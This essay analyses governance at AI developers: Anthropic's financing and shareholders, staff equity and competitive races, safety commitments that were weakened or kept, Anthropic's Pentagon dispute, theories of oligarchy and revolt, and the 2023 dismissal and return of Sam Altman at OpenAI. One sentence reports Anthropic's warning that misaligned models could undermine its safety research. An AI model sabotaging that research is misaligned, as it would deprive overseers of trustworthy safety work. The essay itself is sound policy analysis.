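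Some of Anthropic's suppliers also offer it financing and own its shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the same time, which halved the further financing Anthropic could request from Google. After these sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%.

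Suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, but their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that these contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The rights would matter most if Anthropic ran short of money, which a long pause in development could cause.

Anthropic looks unlikely to run short of money soon. It has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and the share sales added about $117 billion. Together, that would cover the first year's payments three and a half times over, even with no revenue, so Anthropic can afford to hold back a model for months. It would struggle if sales grew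 little for years, because it made these commitments on the assumption that sales would keep rising.

### Shares for staff and races between rivals

AI developers pay staff partly in shares, which can make employees much more willing to take risks. Suppose a risky release is equally likely to triple a company's value or wipe it out. An employee with only a salary could lose her job and gains nothing if the release succeeds. An employee with $1 million in shares would end up with either $3 million or nothing, an average of $1.5 million. She can also find another job easily, because AI researchers are scarce.

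Employees' shares can gain a lot of value quickly. In February 2024, OpenAI let employees sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million could now sell them for about $2.8 million. A delay that threatened such a sale would cost her far more than a director with no shares.

Rivals influence a company's decisions even though they have no stake or role in it. In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of Claude but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic had lost its lead by waiting, and the delay did not prevent a race.

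OpenAI has faced the same pressure. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Some employees later said the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A committee with the right to halt the release would have had very little time to study the results.

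### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling the bidder her shares. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution, but her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. If she cares only about harm she is responsible for, she weighs the pollution at half a cent against her $1,000 gain and sells.

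Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins even if most of them didn't want the company to pollute. A board that foresees this may let the company pollute to raise profits and keep bidders away.

Directors of an ordinary company may also feel legally bound to accept a high offer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter.

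Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's mission with unequal voting rights, charter provisions or a board like a charitable foundation's, all of which take power from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic tried versions of this approach, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. A private startup has few shareholders and little to fear from a hostile bidder. But it depends on researchers and computing suppliers, and both companies gave these groups large stakes in future profits.

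The note calls an AI company's employees and cloud providers "superstakeholders". They want higher profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company, employees by leaving and cloud providers by switching off its servers. The note's main evidence is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after staff threatened to quit and Microsoft offered them jobs. But the note says it "can only speculate" about what drove those events.

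The note considers two main remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear long after the usual three-year period. A company could also sell cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion would dilute everyone's stake, so staff and investors would have a reason to defend the mission. But few investors want such debt, and AI developers need enormous sums. The note therefore concludes that the public should not leave serious AI risks to private arrangements.

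### Protections that developers weakened

If the superstakeholder argument is right, we would expect staff or suppliers to have driven most of the decisions to weaken protections. The table lists the main decisions since 2019, including some that strengthened them.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI caps its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment | OpenAI's board | Added |
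| 2021 | Google ends talks on DeepMind's independence | Google's leaders | Refused |
| May 2024 | xAI gives up its PBC status | xAI, under Musk's control | Removed |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance | Google's leaders | Removed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | OpenAI's leaders | Weakened |
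| May 2025 | OpenAI abandons its plan to end nonprofit control | OpenAI's board, after talks with two attorneys general | Kept |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Anthropic's executives and board | Weakened |
| October 2025 | OpenAI ends the profit cap | OpenAI's board, under investors' conditions | Removed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to stop training if safety work falls behind | Anthropic's executives and board | Removed |
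| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic's executives | Kept |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's executives | Kept |

**OpenAI's profit cap.** The cap sent any profits above the limit to the nonprofit. With a limit of 100 times its investment, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before reaching it. The cap was likely to matter only if AI made OpenAI one of the richest companies in history, which was the outcome OpenAI had designed it for. Whatever changes OpenAI made to the limits in 2023, the 2025 restructuring formally ended them.

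In return, the nonprofit got 26% of the company. Suppose investors' caps came to a total of *C*, and the company eventually paid out *V*. In a simple version of the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps, or *V* − *C*. Under the new one it receives 0.26*V*, if new share sales don't dilute its stake. The old arrangement was better for the nonprofit if

*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C* / 0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*

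Assuming the caps totalled $1.3 trillion, the exchange would give the nonprofit more money than the caps would have if the company is moderately successful, but less if payouts pass about $1.8 trillion.

The nonprofit had control, but its own board agreed to remove the cap after investors demanded it. Many of those investors were neither staff nor suppliers, so the note seems to have underrated ordinary investors, who can have great power over a company that constantly needs more money.

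When Google bought DeepMind, it promised an ethics board and agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. DeepMind's leaders later sought a more independent structure with no ordinary shareholders, like those some charities use. They argued that no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Google ended the talks and kept ethical oversight largely with its own senior executives.

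Google's ownership decided the outcome. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan that year. DeepMind's founders had valuable skills, but when they sold the company they also sold the right to decide whatever the original deal left open. Independence might not have solved their funding problem, since OpenAI was independent in 2019 and still turned to Microsoft for money and computing power.

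In 2023, with ChatGPT threatening Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Two years later, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's revised AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons and surveillance. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI.

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) by May 2024, about a year after the company was created and while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later that month, but there is no public evidence that investors had asked for the change. The public did not learn of the change until August 2025. Musk's control of xAI made the decision easy, and PBC status gave no outsider the power to stop it.

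Rivals had a much clearer influence on published safety frameworks. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax a safeguard in response to a rival only if it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. Anthropic also cited rivals when it dropped its pledge in February 2026, and its trust had no veto over the change.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer required protection against certain sophisticated employees who might steal the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 eight days later. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but changing it just before it applied invites suspicion.

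Owners and executives seem to have made most of these decisions because they came to see a protection as a handicap and had the authority to remove it. Staff and suppliers had no visible part in most of them. They may still have had some influence, since managers who expect a revolt can give in before anyone threatens one, but that explanation is more complicated and fits the record less well.

### Protections that survived

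OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control in May 2025 is the best evidence that a control structure can matter. Its leaders had wanted to end that control, and investors had made $20 billion in funding conditional on restructuring. But a charity owned the controlling rights, so two attorneys general had legal grounds to object. If OpenAI had been an ordinary public benefit corporation, its leaders would probably have got what they wanted.

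Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is weaker evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but no clear gain in its ability to find them. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

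The delay cost Anthropic some early sales, though the publicity may have made up for part of the loss. Anthropic's safety policy allowed its executives to decide alone, and there is no public evidence that the board or the trust pushed them to delay. OpenAI, which has a very different structure, also held back models in 2026. Leaders at both companies had good business reasons not to release a model that might cause a disaster, so Anthropic would probably have done much the same without the trust.

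### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government is an unusual customer because it can punish a company that turns it down. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic then wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

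In February 2026, after Anthropic refused these terms, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

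The victory was only partial, because on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract was small for Anthropic, which took in nearly $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat because it could scare away companies that also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic kept fighting it for months, including while it prepared to go public.

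Anthropic's leaders, rather than its trust, seem to have been responsible for the refusal. They refused two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, and long before the founders got their special votes. Anthropic's structure may have given them some confidence that investors couldn't easily replace them. But OpenAI also has a protected mission, and it announced its own Pentagon agreement within about a day of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out the same two uses.

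Some scholars think leaders should have less freedom to spend investors' money on a mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that unelected directors at leading AI companies can override shareholders' interests. They compare the arrangement with the one at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever used to own.

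In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever, its owner, faced a backlash from some investors and American states, and the next year it sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. The brand's independent board sued but could not reverse the deal. The case supports Fried and Reiter's warning that guardians of a mission can impose costs on people who never chose them. It also suggests that such guardians have little power against an owner who can sell the business despite their objections.

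### What Anthropic tells investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to weigh other interests against theirs. That disclosure should make it harder for a shareholder to claim that Anthropic misled her if it later gives up revenue for safety, but it doesn't require Anthropic to make that trade.

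The Pentagon dispute is the clearest example in the prospectus of a principle that may cost investors money. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic describes its technology as a possible source of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The losses from a single disaster could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. On that reasoning, some spending on safety protects shareholders too. The conflict is sharper when a precaution costs Anthropic money but mostly protects other people.

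Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Its leaders therefore have a strong commercial reason to hand more research to Claude, although Anthropic warns in the same document that misaligned models could undermine its safety research.

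## Why do some ruling groups keep control while others are overthrown?

Commercial pressure has changed many decisions at AI developers, but it has rarely removed the people who make them. For more than two thousand years, political thinkers have studied why some small ruling groups last and others fall. They wrote about cities, parties and dictatorships, but companies also have rivals at the top, resentful people below, and rewards to hand out.

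### Who revolts, and why

Aristotle, in *Politics*, tried to explain what overthrows each kind of government and what preserves it. He classed governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit. He called government for the common good kingship when one person rules, aristocracy when a few rule and constitutional government when many rule. When the rulers serve themselves, he called the three forms tyranny, oligarchy and democracy, using "democracy" to mean the poor ruling in their own interest.

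Aristotle defined oligarchy as rule by people who hold power because they are rich. He thought the small number of rulers was almost an accident, since the rich happen to be few. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet on this principle, because their votes come from their shares. Anthropic makes a more aristocratic claim, that its founders are especially fit to protect its mission. But Aristotle warned that oligarchs tend to think being superior in one respect makes them superior in all.

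In his account, the most general cause of revolt is a feeling of unfairness, justified or not. People rebel when they believe they are equal to those who have more, or superior to those who have just as much.

Oligarchies are also in danger when their rulers fall out with each other. At Cnidos, so few of the leading men could hold office that they began to quarrel. The people then chose one of them as a leader and overthrew the rest. Pharsalus also had few rulers, but they got on well and kept control of a large city.

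If companies work the same way, the most dangerous rebel is someone near the top who feels cheated. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits this pattern. Musk, a co-founder who no longer had any say, accused the others of enriching themselves. Aristotle thought most people don't much mind being left out of government, but are furious if they think their rulers are stealing public money, so he wanted laws that made it impossible to profit from office. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake, nearly meet that standard. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation do not. Giving staff shares, however, probably makes fewer of them feel cheated.

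He also described how rulers lose control gradually. The city of Thurii had a law that made generals wait five years between terms. Some young officers who were popular with the soldiers wanted to repeal it, and the magistrates gave way because they thought the other laws would survive. More changes followed, and the officers' faction took control of the city. On this view, small amendments to a developer's safety policy deserve close attention even when each one looks reasonable.

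### Dividing power

Polybius, in *The Histories*, credited Rome's success partly to the way it divided power. He was a Greek who came to Rome as a hostage in 167 BC and got to know its leading families. A Roman consul in the field seemed to have absolute power, but his army depended on the senate for grain, clothing and pay. The people could reject his treaties and made him account for his conduct when he left office. A single tribune, an official who had to follow the people's wishes, could stop the senate from deciding anything. The people, in turn, had reason to be wary of opposing the senate, because it controlled public contracts and its members judged most important civil cases.

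Each of these bodies could withhold something the others needed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, a power rather like a tribune's. But the Foundation and the company share most of their directors, as if most of the tribunes had been senators. Anthropic's trust is more separate from the company, but it can't cut off Anthropic's money or computers. Anthropic's suppliers can, and they have no duty to protect its mission.

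Polybius thought that every simple form of government decays from within, as iron rusts. The aristocrats who replace a tyrant govern well at first. Their children inherit power without having lived through the tyranny, and use it to enrich and amuse themselves until the people drive them out.

If founders can pass control to their heirs, it could outlast whatever abilities justified it. Musk, for example, can pass his SpaceX shares, which carry ten votes each, to relatives and trusts. Anthropic's founders' share avoids this problem because it lapses once fewer than three founders remain in the group.

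Polybius expected Rome to decline eventually, and about a century after his death an emperor ruled it. One common explanation is that soldiers depended on their generals for land and plunder, so the senate lost control of the armies. A board that once controlled the budget may similarly lose control of a chief executive who can raise billions from investors on his own reputation.

### Why members lose control to their leaders

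Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, was an active member of Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The party believed in equality, but a small group of officials ran it. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, Michels wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy", arguing that a small group comes to run every large organisation.

Ten thousand members can't meet every week or settle every dispute, so they elect delegates. As the work gets more complicated, the delegates need training and full-time pay. They soon know far more than the members, who get only summary reports. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the delegates gain real authority. The members can still dismiss them, but nobody else is ready to do the job.

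A leader who is hard to replace can get his way by threatening to resign. In 1864 a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed changing its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, said he would quit unless the association protected him from such friction. The association expelled the member. In 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned their seats after disagreeing with ordinary party members about a general strike. All but three won re-election.

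Michels thought that leaders who stay united always win fights with their members. When leaders do lose power, it is usually because a rival group is ready to take over. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive without a credible successor is therefore in a weak position, even if it has the legal right to do so. Michels's argument also counts against simple plans for stakeholder control. If staff or users elected representatives to a developer's board, the representatives might soon have more in common with the other directors than with the people who elected them.

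Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties, a weaker claim than an iron law. The best-known exception is an American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). It had two permanent parties, and its members regularly voted leaders out. The opposition always had experienced people ready to take office, so the leaders were never indispensable.

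### Loyalty and the size of the pool

Selectorate theory tries to explain which leaders stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The same four political scientists developed the theory in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

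Suppose a leader has 100 units of reward to give out each year and needs 10 supporters (*W*) from a pool of 1,000 (*S*). She can give each supporter up to 10 units. A rival offers one of them the same amount to change sides. Once he is in power, he will pick the 10 people he likes best from the whole pool, and the defector has a *W*/*S* chance, or 1%, of being among them. After the first year, changing sides is therefore worth an average of 0.1 units a year, compared with 10 for staying loyal. If the pool had only 20 people, the chance would be 50% and changing sides would be worth 5 units a year.

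The leader can take advantage of this by paying her supporters less. In a simplified version of the model, she has *R* units a year and pays each supporter *g*, and supporters value each year's reward at a fraction δ of the previous year's. The rival can offer *R*/*W* in his first year, but after that he will pay the members of his coalition only *g*. Supporters stay loyal if

*g* / (1 − δ) ≥ *R*/*W* + (δ / (1 − δ)) × (*W*/*S*) × *g*

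The smallest payment that keeps them loyal is

*g* = (1 − δ)(*R*/*W*) / (1 − δ*W*/*S*)

If δ is 0.9, she must pay each supporter about 1.01 units when the pool has 1,000 people and about 1.82 when it has 20. In total, she pays about 10 of her 100 units with the larger pool and 18 with the smaller one, and can keep the rest. If the pool had only 10 people, she would need all of them and would have to pay out all 100 units.

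A leader can therefore make her supporters more loyal by making them easier to replace. Iskyan's *Holding On To Power* reprints an extract from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book by two of the theory's authors, that uses Louis XIV of France as an example. Louis opened senior army and government posts to people from outside the old nobility. His inner circle then knew he had plenty of other candidates, and he stayed on the throne until he died of old age. The extract applies the same reasoning to chief executives, who can't rule alone either.

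Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to control Meta alone, and his directors depend on those votes to keep their seats. Hundreds of executives could probably replace any of them, so the theory predicts that directors will rarely defy him. At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders can cast the founders' votes as a block, and nobody else can join the pool. *W*/*S* is therefore 4/7, or 57%, so a founder who changed sides would have a good chance of a place in the next majority. That should make their majority less stable than one founder's control, unless friendship and shared beliefs hold it together. The model includes such ties under the term *affinity*, and two of the seven founders are siblings.

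The size of the coalition also affects what a leader does with her power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader who can spend $1,000 either on private rewards for her supporters or on a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs only 10 supporters, they prefer the money because each gets $100, but if she needs 100, they prefer the public good because each would get only $10. The preference switches at 50 supporters, where the private reward is also worth $20 each.

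Whether broader control would make a developer more careful depends on what the new members of the coalition want. Safety benefits everyone, but a thousand shareholders may mostly want a higher share price, which benefits all of them and does nothing for anyone else.

The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it first appeared. The 2003 book found that countries with larger coalitions had higher spending, better health and more freedom. Democracies usually have large coalitions, so the book needed to separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's statistical method attributed any overlap between the two effects to coalition size alone. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or changed direction. The book had estimated that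 the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected figure.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a think tank, found the book persuasive but thought it sometimes explained events after the fact instead of deriving them from the model. The reasoning about replaceable supporters is still useful for thinking about boards, but these tests compared countries, so they don't show how well it works in companies.

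### How one person can make or break a revolt

Selectorate theory treats each supporter's choice separately, but people deciding whether to rebel also watch each other. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. Joining is safer in a large crowd, and people differ in how much safety they want.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person would still break a window, but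 nobody would join, because everyone else would need at least two others to be rioting already.

More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the fraction of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and let *r*(*t*) be the fraction who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the revolt stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The average threshold doesn't determine the result. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would call one a mob of radicals and the other a group of solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

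Granovetter lists strikes among the uses of his threshold model, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers. At an AI developer, a job offer from a competitor would lower an employee's threshold, and shares she would lose by leaving would raise it. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed against their board in 2023 looks like the kind of cascade the model describes. Managers who want to know whether their staff might revolt would need to know whether anyone is willing to go first and whether enough people would quickly follow. They will learn little about this from a survey of average morale.

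Real crowds are probably less fragile than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make collective behaviour more predictable. For example, if any one of the 99 bystanders in the second crowd joins on impulse, there are two rioters, which is enough for the people with threshold 2 to join, and the riot spreads to everyone. A workforce that is nearly ready to revolt may therefore do so despite a small gap in its thresholds.

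### Leaving or complaining

Someone who is unhappy with an organisation can also leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that the option of leaving can weaken or strengthen the people who complain.

Albert Hirschman began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most forceful critics, and the state covered the lost income. The same thing can happen to a developer whose most worried researchers resign one at a time. In the threshold model, the people with the lowest thresholds leave first, and those who stay are waiting for someone else to start objecting. Anthropic's founders did much the same when they left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021.

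But a complaint has more force if the person making it could leave, because managers can ignore an employee who has nowhere else to go. Hirschman thought voice worked best when members could leave but were reluctant to, and he called this reluctance loyalty. A loyal employee stays long enough to argue, and managers take her threat to resign seriously because they know she would rather stay.

Hirschman later revised his view of how leaving and protesting interact. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, he described how emigration had long removed the government's opponents from the country. In 1989, however, the sight of thousands leaving through Hungary encouraged others to stay and protest, and the government fell. Mass public departures can show everyone how weak a ruling group has become. Staff should therefore have much more power over a developer if they threaten to leave together than if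 they leave one by one.

He also pointed out that people can't fully leave some things. A parent who moves her child to a private school still lives in a society that public schools helped shape. A researcher who quits over a reckless release will still live with its consequences. That gives her a reason to stay and argue, or at least to explain publicly why she left.

### How far does a company resemble a state?

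In the UC Davis Law Review, Lin compares chief executives with American presidents and finds important differences in how they are elected, what they aim for and whom they serve. Three other differences matter for predicting revolts.

First, staff can leave much more easily than citizens can. In the selectorate example, a supporter who abandoned the leader could expect 0.1 a year. An AI researcher might get 9 from a competitor, so making her easy to replace inside the company does little to keep her loyal. The theory should therefore work better for directors, who would struggle to find a similar seat, than for leading researchers.

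A researcher who objects to her employer's pace may find that every comparable employer moves just as fast. Users and the public have even less choice, because they can stop using a product but can't escape the effects of a dangerous model. In that respect a developer is more like a government to them, except that they don't elect its leaders.

The second difference is that shares tie staff to the company. A dictator's supporters lose their privileges if he falls, so they defend him. Employees' shares keep their value under a new chief executive who runs the company well, so employees should be less attached to any particular leader. But if they believe the company would be worth much less without its current leader, they have a financial reason to keep him.

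Courts are the third difference. Selectorate theory depends on challengers breaking their promises once they have power. At a company, a challenger can put some promises in a contract that courts will enforce, which should make it easier to recruit supporters. Courts also protect whoever has the formal rights. An angry crowd could drive out the rulers of a Greek city, but Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, however unfair they think his control is.

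Weak shareholder control can protect both good and bad leaders. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) models a company whose shareholders have little control over the board. Bad chief executives are safer there, but so are directors who want to resist biased or badly informed shareholders. We therefore can't infer how a founder will use his job security from the fact that he has it.

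Courts are also much better at enforcing a board's votes than at making employees cooperate. A judge can confirm that a board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, but can't order the company's researchers to keep working for the successor.

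## Why could OpenAI's board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman stick?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By Monday night nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave unless he came back, and on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate him.

### Six directors and no shareholders to answer to

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Investors had no vote on the board, and the directors chose their own successors. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

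David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers paid him, but this part of his testimony is fairly uncontroversial.

The board had a majority against Altman partly because it had shrunk. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, which reduced the board from nine to six. The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have needed a fifth vote on the larger board. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

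### Friday to Wednesday

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid" with the board. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". It also said Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports three more departures, including the director of research.

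Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know about the dismissal beforehand. By Saturday his lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them.

By Sutskever's account, the directors also explored merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. They discussed the idea on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

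OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director could defend that answer, because the nonprofit's mission did not require OpenAI to survive, but it was frightening for employees to hear.

On Sunday the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023). In the same statement, he said he looked forward to working with Shear.

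Staff answered on Monday with a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They said they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They wrote that the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and objected to its replacement of Murati, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. About 500 people had signed by the time the letter became public. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

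Murati was the first to sign, according to Hao's book. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The other three directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, still refused to resign.

The board reached a deal with Altman late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday he was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) also notes that last concession.

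Microsoft had a say in who joined the new board. Nadella acknowledged at the 2026 trial that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). GeekWire describes a group text in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Altman was in the group text, so he was helping to choose the people who would oversee him.

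Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Only the old directors could do this, because they kept their legal powers until they agreed to give them up.

### What the directors had against Altman

Much of the board's case was in a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the outside directors' request and sent only to them, by disappearing email. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial, reports that Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that wasn't conducive to developing AI safely.

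Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that he believed what she told him and did not think to check it with the other people involved. One claim was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model needed a safety review.

Murati repeated that claim under oath in 2026, testifying that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also accused him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

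McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe what Altman told them. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

Altman described himself in court as honest and trustworthy. He blamed "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

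After the crisis, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Stokel-Walker notes that the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced the findings.

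The review deserves some weight because the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. But OpenAI didn't publish the full report, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back.

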